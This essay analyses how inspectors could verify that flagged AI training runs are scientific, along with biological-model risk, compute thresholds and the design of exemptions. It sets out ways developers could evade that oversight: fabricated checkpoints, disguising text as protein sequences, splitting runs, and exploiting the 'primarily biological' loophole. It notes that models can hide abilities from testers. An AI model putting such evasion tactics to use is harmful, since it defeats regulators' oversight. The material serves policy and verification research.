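*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as for data samples to calculate how many stretches an inspector should re-run, with s now standing for the share of stretches that the developer fabricated. The inspector must choose the stretches after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints. If 1% are fabricated, the inspector needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of catching one. If half are fabricated, ten draws would miss them all only about once in a thousand times. A developer who wants a capable language model out of a declared weather run has to use much of the compute on text, so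 the fabricated share will usually be large and the inspector will need fewer draws.

SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier also trains a complete reference model to compare statistics. Re-running the chosen stretches took under 1.5 seconds, but the tests used tiny networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. A regulator could drop the reference model, since the re-runs were mainly responsible for catching the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

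Re-running training exposes nearly everything a developer has, including data, code and weights. Shavit suggests doing it on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes at first, and the real files would never leave the cluster. Such clusters still have to be built, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the open engineering tasks. The inspector also needs hardware similar to the developer's. To get around this for very large machines, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a stretch of training on its own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces are small enough for the inspector to check.

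The code needs checking too. Baker and colleagues point out that "training" code could overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data, and a re-run would reproduce the false result perfectly. They propose requiring code with the structure of gradient descent, in which the function that updates the weights receives only gradients. Rules like this might defeat the known attacks, but they don't prove that the check is secure.

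### Testing the finished model

The finished model is usually the most useful evidence a developer could provide, although an inspector who can only send it inputs learns less than one who has the weights. An inspector can easily test a weather model by giving it past states of the atmosphere and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This takes only inference, so it should work even for the largest models.

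A good score shows that the model can forecast the weather, but not that it lacks other abilities, and Choi and colleagues note that developers can hide abilities from outside testers. A manipulated model can also keep nearly the same average score. Su and colleagues secretly manipulated an image classifier to give chosen wrong answers for ten examples. All ten changes worked, while accuracy on the normal test fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

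An inspector who has the weights could train the model briefly on text and see whether it learns suspiciously fast. Shavit mentions short fine-tuning as a way to measure a model's abilities, but none of these studies has tried it on a scientific model. The inspector must also know that the weights came from the flagged run. Otherwise, a developer could train a chatbot and present a downloaded weather model instead. Re-running the last stretch of training would connect the weights to the run.

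### A run declared as weather training

Suppose a detector flags a run on 1,024 A100s at a weather service that lasts 16 days. The service declares a transformer with 10 billion weights that treats each point of a 720 by 1,440 grid as a token. It says the model made 50 passes through about 58,000 states from ERA5, or 2.9 million examples. The inspector can estimate the compute from the declared model and data:

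6 × 10¹⁰ × 1,036,800 × 2.9 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

and then from the chips, at 40% utilisation:

1,024 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 1.38 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The two figures agree, so the declaration is at least consistent. If the chips had run for 60 days, the second figure would be 6.6 × 10²³, and the service would have to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since a utilisation of 11% would account for the difference and GraphCast's was only about 5%. Logs of training speed would help to check this.

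| The inspector asks for | Answers that support the claim | Answers that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, number of weights, number of passes | The two estimates agree | Much more compute than the declared model needs, and no sign of slow training |
| A commitment to the dataset, and 50 records that the inspector picks | The records match the public copy of ERA5 | Records with no counterpart in ERA5 |
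| The training code | Input on a grid, and a loss measured on physical variables | A program that splits text into tokens, or a second source of data |
| Ten stretches of training to re-run | Each re-run ends close to the saved checkpoint | A re-run on suitable hardware ends well outside the tolerance |
| A late checkpoint to test | Good forecasts for years outside the training data | Poor forecasts after 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

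Training data is unusually easy to check for weather models. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could show where their samples sit in a large public dataset. The inspector can then repeat the declared preprocessing on the public copy and compare the values digit by digit, which also stops anyone from hiding text in the last digits of a temperature field. A weather service gives up almost no confidentiality by opening its samples, because the data is already public. It loses this advantage if it adds its own observations, and a drug company with private protein sequences doesn't have it at all.

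Random sampling would probably reveal any training text that the service hid in the committed dataset. A language model trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP would need roughly 770 billion tokens, by the rule of about 20 tokens per weight, and that text would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. The weather data takes up about 17 TB, so text would make up at least 8% of the total. Fifty samples drawn in proportion to file size would include some of it with a probability of about 98% or more. A service that was careful to avoid detection would therefore leave the text out of the commitment.

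An inspector can check what a model was trained on by re-running parts of the training from saved checkpoints. If the service saved 500 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running ten of the stretches between them would take 2% of the original compute, or about five days on 64 A100s. If half the stretches involved text, the inspector would almost certainly detect it. If only 5% did, the chance of detection would be about 40%, but 5% of this run is only 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the thresholds in most rules.

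No single type of evidence in the table confirms the claim. Matching data, clean code and successful re-runs would together come close to confirming it. I expect a failed re-run would be the hardest result for an honest service to explain.

A refusal to cooperate is also some evidence. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit, and a service that trains on public data has few secrets to protect by refusing. If the service claims that the detector mistook a conventional simulation for training, the inspector can re-run the simulation between two of its saved states, as Baker and colleagues suggest for physics programs.

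### The output layer as a criterion

An inspector with a checkpoint can tell the size of the model's vocabulary from its last layer, which scores every possible symbol. If the network represents each position by 4,096 numbers, a protein model with 30 symbols needs about 120,000 weights in that layer, while a text model with 100,000 tokens needs about 410 million. A weather model usually has no vocabulary, because its last layer produces physical values such as temperature and wind speed. The inspector can read this from the size of one array or from attested code, without seeing the training data.

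A large vocabulary is fairly strong evidence against the claim that a model handles only proteins. Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, so a protein model has little use for 100,000 symbols unless its developer has grouped amino acids into longer fragments.

A small vocabulary proves much less, since some language models process text one character at a time. Text can also be disguised as protein data. Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, while two amino acids in a row have 20 × 20 = 400 possible combinations. A developer could therefore assign a different pair of amino acids to each byte value and convert a library of books into "protein sequences". A model trained on them would output amino acids, which a short program could convert back into English.

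Disguising text as amino acid sequences increases the compute needed for training. A token of English is about four bytes, which would become eight amino acids. By the 6ND formula, training a model of the same size on the same text would take about eight times as much compute, which makes the run more likely to cross a threshold. But a developer could reduce the extra compute with a network that groups symbols internally, so an inspector shouldn't rely on it.

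Inspecting the data would expose the disguise more reliably. Baker and colleagues suggest using frequency analysis, a codebreaking technique. In the simplest version of the disguise, the pair that stands for a space would be far too common for a natural protein, though a cleverer code could even out the frequencies. The researchers also suggest measuring how well an existing model predicts the data. ESM-2, which was trained on natural proteins, should do much worse on disguised text. It might also do badly on unusual artificial proteins, so a poor score would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that the data was disguised.

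### When a scientific model is later trained on text

After training a scientific model, a developer can also replace its input and output layers with new ones for text and continue training on text, while the layers in between keep their weights. In the invented 10-billion-weight model, an output layer for 100,000 tokens would add only about 4% to the weights if the network had a width of 4,096. Developers already normally start from a finished scientific model, as ProtLingo's developers did with ESM-2.

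Evidence about the original run does not show what is being trained in this later one. Even if an inspector correctly cleared the weather model, the text training uses new data and has to be declared and checked separately.

The compute used for further training also has to be added to the model's total. Suppose a developer takes the weather model trained with 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and trains it on text with another 9 × 10²² FLOP. Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the text run looks acceptable by itself, although the model has now received 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer could then repeat the step. Shavit describes the general form of this trick, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

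Compute spent on weather training should still count when a developer continues training the checkpoint on text. Weather training may well teach a model little about language, though none of these studies measured this. But a developer who believes it does can start the text run from random weights and lose almost nothing, so one who insists on keeping the checkpoint presumably thinks it is useful. The earlier compute clearly should count for a "protein" model that learned from disguised text, because replacing its output layer would turn it into an ordinary language model with little extra compute.

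Shavit proposes that developers generate each run's starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that inspectors can regenerate the weights and check where the run started. A run that starts from any other weights must name its parent checkpoint. Signed statements can similarly form a chain, since the hash of the model one run produces should match the hash of the model the next run starts from.

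The chain will have gaps where the parent model was trained on unmonitored chips or by another organisation. If the parent is published, its training compute can be estimated from the number of weights and training tokens to fill the gap. For example, a team that further trained the largest ESM-2 model on text would start its count at about 9 × 10²² FLOP instead of zero.

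## Biological models: when a scientific run is itself the concern

A model that can design useful proteins or genomes might also help someone design dangerous ones, even if it can't do general-purpose tasks. An inspector who confirms that a flagged run is training a protein or DNA model could therefore reasonably close the case as out of scope only if general-purpose AI were the sole concern.

Some recent evidence suggests that the concern is realistic. In August 2026, *Science* published an experiment by Samuel King and colleagues, who trained models on millions of natural genomes and used the models to design complete viruses. Sixteen of the designs worked in laboratory tests, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and a mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural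 phage. The most obvious use is therefore medical. In a commentary in the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke argued that AI can now compose viral genomes but that the governance needed to steer this safely does not exist.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects people. Experts also told the Washington Post that a large gap remains between a design on a computer and a working organism, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*.

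Biological models also raise a different risk from chatbots. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead says the usual worry about chatbots is that they could teach novices what experts already know, whereas some biological tools could extend what experts can do. He thinks most of these tools pose limited risks and that novices would struggle to use them. That may be getting easier. Coding agents have made the software behind biological tools more accessible since mid-2025, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation.

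### The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110

The United States has already tried to treat biological training runs as a concern in their own right. Executive Order 14110 set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers above either threshold had to report to the government their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour. Both thresholds were temporary, applying until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a fuller definition.

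The order doesn't explain why the biological figure was a thousandth of the general one. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the broad concern that people could misuse biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get around safety screening. A witness before Canadian legislators gave a more specific reason, in a transcript on openparliament.ca: a model trained on biological sequences needs less compute to become dangerous. That is an outsider's reading, and it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10²³ rather than 10²² or 10²⁴.

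The drafters may simply have chosen the biological threshold by looking at which models existed. TIME (2023) reported that, according to an official, they had set the general threshold to miss current models and catch the next generation. The biological threshold would have had roughly the same effect. When Epoch AI checked in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it.

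President Trump revoked the order when he took office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The Commerce Department had already proposed a permanent reporting rule. Akin's summary of it in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives only the 10²⁶ figure for models.

The wording about biological data survives in a US Treasury rule, published in November 2024, that restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. The rule prohibits certain investments in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is primarily biological sequences. Investors must also notify the Treasury about companies whose models exceed 10²³ operations, whatever the data. The biological threshold for prohibition is a tenth of the general one, whereas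 in the executive order it was a thousandth. Training xTrimoPGLM, which a Chinese company helped to develop, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so based on that model alone, an investor would have to notify the Treasury but could still invest.

This rule is still in force. Congress has since written the investment restrictions into statute, and the Treasury has until about March 2027 to issue new regulations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

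### How a larger model could avoid the biological threshold

The word "primarily" leaves a large gap in the reporting requirement. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence without having to report it, as long as most of the training data was something else and total compute stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 1.4 trillion tokens of known protein sequences would be only 14% of the 10 trillion or so that a language model of 10²⁵ FLOP learns from, so the lower threshold wouldn't apply. But 14% of the compute is

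0.14 × 10²⁵ = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 14 times the biological threshold and more than twice the compute used for xTrimoPGLM. Epoch AI thinks such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological models that developers would have had to report.

A developer could also exploit this gap deliberately. Adding slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text to xTrimoPGLM's 1 trillion protein tokens would have made biology a minority of its training data. For a model of the same size, this would roughly double the compute to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still about a hundredth of the general threshold. Doubling the cost of a large run is a deterrent for a university, but perhaps not for a company that wanted the model to handle text anyway.

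Galactica, a language model with 120 billion weights that Meta released in 2022, is the historical example. Meta trained it with more than 10²³ operations, mostly on text but also on UniProt, a protein database, and RefSeq, which links DNA sequences to RNA and proteins. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably wouldn't have covered Galactica, because biology wasn't the majority of its data. Halstead nevertheless lists it with xTrimoPGLM and ESM3 as the only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the biological compute threshold when he wrote. He may have applied only the compute condition. Still, if two research groups can classify a well-documented model differently, an inspector with a power trace has little chance of applying the clause correctly.

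### How many developers use safeguards

Most developers of biological models don't document any precautions against misuse, so a rule-writer can't assume that developers are already addressing the gap. Of the 1,196 biology models in the Epoch AI survey mentioned earlier, published in February 2026, only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, which the survey included because people use them for biology. Among the other biology models, the figure was 1.4%.

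The researchers began with about 34,000 search results from three databases of scientific papers. One language model screened the abstracts and then the full papers, and another extracted details such as the training data and any safeguards. People reviewed 72 notable models and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This would have caught safeguards reported in error, but not ones that were missed, so the true figure may be a little higher.

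Judging by the percentages, about 17 models other than frontier language models had safeguards. Developers applied safety techniques after the main training to about 11 of these, filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data for about six, and screened the output users received for only one. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had tests for risky abilities.

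In an earlier Epoch AI survey of more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov also found safeguards in fewer than 3%. They noticed that the most capable models tended to have more protection, which is somewhat reassuring.

The survey shows that a regulator can't assume somebody has already checked a given biological model for risks. The 1.4% figure doesn't mean that the other 98.6% are dangerous, though. Many of the models do things like predict how strongly a drug binds to its target, and their developers may have had no reason to add a safeguard. Epoch AI also didn't assess whether the existing safeguards work.

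### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

The best-known models trained on filtered data are the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to Epoch AI, both developers removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences before training. The reasoning is that a model will be worse at designing things that were absent from its training data. The filter probably reduces ordinary usefulness only slightly, since viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProt's main database, and only some of those entries are for known pathogens.

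But anyone who can download a model's weights can continue training it. Epoch AI warns that further training on suitable data can restore an ability its developers tried to leave out. Filtering still has some value, because the person needs the missing data and the skill to use it, but it gives much weaker protection than it would for a model that users can reach only through the developer's servers.

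Further training of this kind would also be nearly invisible to a rule based on compute. Suppose somebody continues training a model of Evo 2's size, 40 billion weights, on 1 billion tokens of any kind. By the 6ND formula, this takes

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is about a four-hundredth of the old biological threshold, and less than a quarter of what Google DeepMind used to train GraphCast. A detector might correctly report training, but a threshold low enough to catch this run would also catch a huge number of harmless ones.

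Continued training is common in biology for ordinary reasons. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey started from someone else's finished model, and 58 started from ESM-2.

### Compute, data, access or DNA synthesis

People who agree that biological models need some control disagree about where to apply it. A regulator could monitor the compute that goes into a model, restrict the data it learns from, limit who can use it, or check orders for the synthetic DNA needed to turn a design into an organism. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers data, AI tools and DNA synthesis separately. Besides setting a compute threshold, the executive order directed agencies to review the security of their biological data and to develop standards for screening DNA orders.

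The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. One commenter on the Treasury Department rule argued that compute has limitations but is easier to administer than other criteria. An inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a protein model is.

Halstead doubts that compute is a good enough guide to the risk of a biological model. Compute predicts the abilities of chatbots fairly well, but biological tools vary much more in what they do, so a small specialised model could be riskier than a large general one. Epoch AI thinks data limits biological AI more than compute does, and NTI also calls data a critical bottleneck. Epoch AI suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities that would help with misuse.

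The sizes of the models support this objection. Most models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 1 billion weights once through all 1.4 trillion known protein tokens would take 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a twelfth of the biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model would need about 12 billion weights to reach the threshold in a single pass. The threshold would therefore miss most biological models even if every developer reported honestly.

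A supporter of the threshold can reply that the government only needs it to decide which models to look at. Another commenter on the Treasury rule made a similar argument, considering the link between compute and biological risk inconclusive. They wanted investors to notify the government about biological models without facing a ban, partly because the notices would help officials understand the field. This argument seems right to me for a reporting rule, where including a harmless model only creates some paperwork, but it is a poor defence of a ban.

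Controls on pathogen data would target what seems to be the real constraint. A third commenter told the Treasury that separate rules on biological sequence data would be better than compute limits on AI. The restrictions could be narrow, because viral sequences make up a small share of the protein databases. But much of this data is already public. Developers shared the training data for 46% of the models Epoch AI surveyed, and regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers also have good reasons to train models on pathogen data. At least 38 of the models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and some developers in the survey were working on vaccines. A defender of data controls could answer that the controls should apply mainly to new data, especially laboratory measurements of what a sequence does, which are much scarcer than the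 sequences.

Limiting access to finished models avoids some of these problems because a developer can screen users and block requests. But a field with strong traditions of openness would have to change its habits. Epoch AI found downloadable weights for about 23% of models, while only 3.8% were available solely through a service that the developer controls. Halstead observes that users can usually remove the safeguards from a downloaded model cheaply. Access limits would not affect models that have already been released, such as ESM-2. They can also interfere with legitimate work. Researchers told NTI that the safeguards on general AI coding agents often block harmless biology.

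In DNA synthesis screening, a company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with known dangerous sequences and may check who the customer is. This works the same way whether the customer used a large model, a small one or no AI. Halstead wants governments to make screening mandatory for that reason, and many developers of biological tools support it.

The main objection is that AI could design harmful sequences that don't resemble anything on the list. Halstead accepts this and says that screening would have to improve alongside the design tools. The other weakness is that, when he wrote, only some companies screened their orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad without waiting for a treaty, by requiring it of any company that wants to sell there.

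I find the case for synthesis screening the strongest of these, because screening applies at the step where a design becomes physical, however the design was produced. But a hardware rule can't screen DNA orders or remove sequences from a database. At most, it can identify a few very large biological runs early, when officials can still ask the developer about its data and release plans.

### The state of policy in 2026

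American policy has shifted its focus from compute to DNA synthesis. Hopkins describes unusual bipartisan agreement on screening, with support from the industry, but warns of congressional gridlock and of companies gaining too much influence over the rules. A later edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* report that the government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

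Policy on data is less developed. Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would have federal agencies protect biotechnology infrastructure and systems that hold genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bills are meant to keep attackers out of these systems and wouldn't regulate which pathogen sequences a developer may use for training.

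The government may also have too few people to run any of this. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of President Biden's term and has since relied on a handful, some of them part-time or borrowed from other agencies, according to the Washington Post story that UNN reported on.

Very little regulation covers biological models themselves. The state laws probably exclude pure protein models because their output is narrow. Halstead reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, though he expects it to cover future models that combine language with advanced biological abilities. A laboratory in California or France could therefore train a protein model with 10²⁴ FLOP this year without having to report the run under any of the AI rules discussed here.

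### Weather and materials models

The argument about biology doesn't carry over easily to other sciences. The executive order and the Treasury rule both reserve their lower compute thresholds for biological sequence data, so a weather or materials model would be subject only to the general thresholds. The Treasury rule also covers AI systems by purpose, regardless of compute, so a weather model that a Chinese company designed exclusively for military use could fall under the investment ban.

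Materials models are a somewhat closer case because they overlap with chemistry. Epoch AI's biology survey includes tools for designing small molecules, and it lists toxins as well as pathogens among the things a misused model might help design. UMA predicts energy and forces. It doesn't propose new molecules, but chemists could use its predictions as one step in designing them. Rule-writers could probably exempt a model like UMA safely under "materials science", but they should check that the wording doesn't also exempt a model built to design toxic compounds.

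## Whether to separate science from general-purpose training, and how

The argument for leaving scientific models out of a hardware rule has four premises: scientific runs pose little of the risk the rule addresses, regulating them is burdensome, inspectors can tell them apart from other runs, and people won't abuse the exemption. Biological models already cast doubt on the first premise, and whether the other three hold depends heavily on what the rule does to the runs it covers.

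Several advocates of strict limits on general AI would still allow some specialised uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, possibly for decades. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The treaty would also restrict AI research, but MIRI's *Summary* lists scientific discovery among the narrow applications that researchers could still pursue.

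Others draw the line in different places. Aguirre, in the 2025 revision of *Keep the Future Human* (2023), proposes a hard limit starting at 10²⁷ FLOP and would protect systems that are small, weak, narrow or passive from liability. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware mechanisms to target general-purpose systems near the frontier. Only a handful of companies build such systems, while many start-ups and academic researchers use AI chips.

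None of these proposals comes from a weather service or a materials laboratory, so the burden the rules would place on scientists has to be inferred mostly from the drafts.

### Risk and cost

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that outputs temperatures and wind speeds doesn't plausibly meet that definition.

A sceptic can answer that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues make this point about AI in general, and it is why they settle for limiting FLOP when they would rather limit abilities.

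This objection is much weaker for weather models than for language models. Almost any ability can show up in text, so a larger language model can surprise its developers in many ways. A weather model's developers decide what it will output before training starts, so the main unknown is how good its forecasts will be. DNA models also have narrow outputs, but the objection still applies to them because a DNA sequence can specify a virus.

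Another worry is that people can apply what they learn from a large scientific run elsewhere. The team that ran AERIS on more than 60,000 GPUs presumably learned a good deal about training any large transformer. But limiting the size of weather models is a poor remedy, because engineers can develop many of the same methods in smaller runs. Scher and colleagues address methods separately, by restricting research and by allowing only techniques on an approved list in runs above 10²² FLOP.

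The costs to science would be high under their draft. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to:

- give officials supervised access to all the training code and data before the run starts
- get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the facility
- use only techniques on the approved list
- hand over checkpoints whenever the technical body asks for them

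Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 GPUs can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $70 million, using a rental price they call optimistic. At that rate, a 10²² FLOP run costs about $7,000. Epoch AI's figure for large biology runs implies a cost closer to ten times that. At either price, the approval process could easily cost more than the training.

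The approved list could be especially burdensome for scientific teams, which often invent architectures and ways of dividing work among chips, as the developers of FourCastNet and AERIS did. They would have to wait for the technical body to approve each one. The draft treaty also assumes that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, and this would apply even to a climate group that had miscounted its FLOP.

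However, these burdens come from a ban with a permit system. If the rule only requires a notice, a weather service fills in a form, and an exemption would spare it little. Even a form is some burden in biology, where Epoch AI found that universities produce most of the publicly documented models, because a university group may have no compliance staff. But it's hard to justify a whole exemption on that basis.

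An exemption also saves operators less than it appears to. They avoid the ban, the approved list and probably some delay, but they still face inspection, because to prove that a run is scientific they have to open much of the same code and data that they would have to open for a permit.

### Telling the runs apart, and trusting the answer

Neither physical signals nor a cloud provider's records can reliably tell a protein model from a language model, so the third premise holds only if the operator cooperates. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying workloads and verifying training data as unsolved problems.

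A supporter of separation can reply that "unsolved" here mostly means unsolved when inspectors can't look inside. A weather service that trains on public data can let them look at almost everything. The premise is therefore fairly safe for weather and climate models, less safe for materials models, and weakest for a company with private protein sequences. One reason to write an exemption field by field is that an exemption for "science" as a whole would treat all of these cases alike.

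The main objection about abuse is that developers gain more from claiming a scientific purpose as the rule gets stricter. The best reply is to make the operator prove the claim, since the operator holds the evidence, and to treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse the exemption. An honest operator with poor records would sometimes be refused, which is tolerable if it means some extra paperwork but bad if it means cancelling a climate model.

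Officials can abuse the distinction too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can each veto an exception. This stops either country from quietly exempting its own projects, but it also lets either one block a rival's climate model for reasons unrelated to safety. Reuel and colleagues warn that a government could also use tools for monitoring AI chips to unreasonably surveil people who use the chips legitimately. If inspectors have to establish the field of every training run, they will always have a reason to read scientists' data.

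### The case for a single number

Opponents of separation first argue for simplicity. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps because a number prevents disputes about what a phrase means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has similar advantages, because developers can estimate it before a run begins and outsiders can check it without learning the details of the model.

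The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, whatever their purpose.

Even a single compute threshold has complications. Scher and colleagues count total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a materials run in 32-bit arithmetic would count double if one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones. People who start with a threshold also tend to add exceptions later. The European Commission wanted conditions that were simple to check, but added a test of the model's output, an override for unusual cases and a page of worked examples. Scher and colleagues began with FLOP and added exceptions for safe activities.

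A defender of a single compute threshold can accept a few exceptions, because deciding one application for a 10²⁵ FLOP climate model takes less work than writing a definition of science that covers every future run. This seems right as long as applications are rare.

Both sides can sometimes draw on Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They conclude that such a crude measure should trigger cheap, reversible requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A developer who shows that a model is safe should be able to drop unnecessary precautions.

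Their filter also assumes that models have already been sorted by generality, because they propose it for general-purpose models. A hardware rule can't assume this, since a detector in a data centre picks up weather models and language models together. If a regulator applies the filter to that mixture, the closer look has to begin by determining what kind of model each one is.

### Confidentiality and a boundary that moves

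Confidentiality may be the best argument against separating science from general-purpose training. Inspectors can enforce a rule that counts only FLOP by using chip-hours, but to exempt science they need to know what the data is. To limit this risk to confidentiality, Scher and colleagues would log every access, forbid inspectors to remove storage devices and let them review data on site, though a drug company might still refuse.

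The objection is weaker for much of science, where a lot is already public. Many developers of biology models share their training data, and Epoch AI found that 58% of the models in its survey had open code for running the model and 28% had open training code. For the rest, a rule-maker could make the exemption optional, so that a company that preferred to keep its sequences private would follow the general rule instead. This works well if the general rule requires a notice, but not if it is a ban, because the company would then have to either disclose its data or give up its model.

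The other difficulty is that the boundary between scientific and general-purpose models will shift. Developers are already combining protein data with ordinary language, as in Trion-1. Scher and colleagues decided against a narrow definition of AI for a related reason. If a treaty covered only today's methods, researchers might develop new ones that fell outside the wording and still led towards superintelligence. They concede that their own definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

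Further training makes it harder to separate scientific models from general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in the original training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. The largest share they know of is 14%, apart from one small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its original training. Their advice makes sense when a rule covers every model from the start. If the rule exempts scientific models, the later run may be the one that matters, because it could turn an exempt model into a general-purpose one.

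Scher and colleagues do count later training, with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. This closes the gap but also catches ordinary scientific practice. A weather service that spent 2 × 10²³ FLOP updating an existing model would need an exception, although it would need only approval to use the same amount of compute to train a new one.

Supporters of separation can answer most of these objections by exempting a particular model with particular outputs, and ending the exemption when either changes. The operator would then have to apply again before training an exempt weather model on text. An exemption for an institution or a field could much more easily end up covering models it wasn't meant for.

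### Four designs on six runs

The arguments are easier to weigh on particular runs. Suppose inspectors face these six, each just above its stated size:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparable real run |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 10²¹ | GraphCast, at 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Materials model | 10²² | None with a published figure |
| Climate model | 10²⁴ | The planned 13-billion-weight AERIS run, at about 4 × 10²⁴ |
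| Protein language model | 10²⁴ | xTrimoPGLM, at 6 × 10²³ |
| Text-and-science model | 10²⁵ | None; a national laboratory might build one |
| Language model | 10²⁶ | Models at the threshold in the American state laws |

The text-and-science model answers questions in ordinary English, so it counts as general-purpose here. Suppose also that the rule-maker wants to restrict general-purpose models, know about large biological models, and leave models for other sciences alone. The thresholds below are illustrative, though most resemble figures in existing rules or proposals.

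| Design | What it catches | Evidence it needs | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 10²⁶ for every field | The language model | Chip-hours | Misses the text-and-science model and the protein model |
| A threshold of 10²⁴, with declared science left out | The language model, and the text-and-science model if officials reject a claim that it is science | Chip-hours, plus proof of the field for every exempt run | Misses the protein model; depends on what "science" means |
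| 10²⁵ for models that generate language, 10²³ for biological sequences, no limit for weather, climate or materials | The language, text-and-science and protein models | The type of data in every run above 10²³, and the shares in mixed runs | Misses small biological models; opens the climate model's data only to clear it |
| Notice at 10²³, restriction at 10²⁵ | Notice for the climate and protein models; restriction for the text-and-science and language models | Chip-hours and a short form; proof of the field only above 10²⁵ | Some paperwork for the climate model; would restrict a much larger one unless officials made an exception |

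The single high threshold correctly classifies the weather, climate and materials models without anyone inspecting a dataset. Its two misses result from where the threshold is set. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover the text-and-science model and still exclude all four purely scientific runs. The protein model would remain below the threshold, but a rule about general-purpose models would need an additional provision to address weapons concerns in any case.

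Exempting declared science performs worst of the four designs. It exempts the protein model, the one scientific run that the rule-maker wanted to know about. It also leaves the status of the text-and-science model dependent on what "science" means. If the word refers to purpose, the laboratory can truthfully say that it built the model for research. If it refers to output, the model does not qualify because it writes English. The European Commission chose output, which is also the better choice for a hardware rule because an inspector can test a model's output but not its developer's intentions. A drafter who insists on this design should exempt named kinds of output, such as fields of physical variables, and not mention science.

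Separate thresholds sort the six runs correctly, at least in theory. Heim and Koessler suggest two tests for a threshold in a specialised field: compute should track risk in that field, and the threshold shouldn't cover so many developers that oversight becomes impractical.

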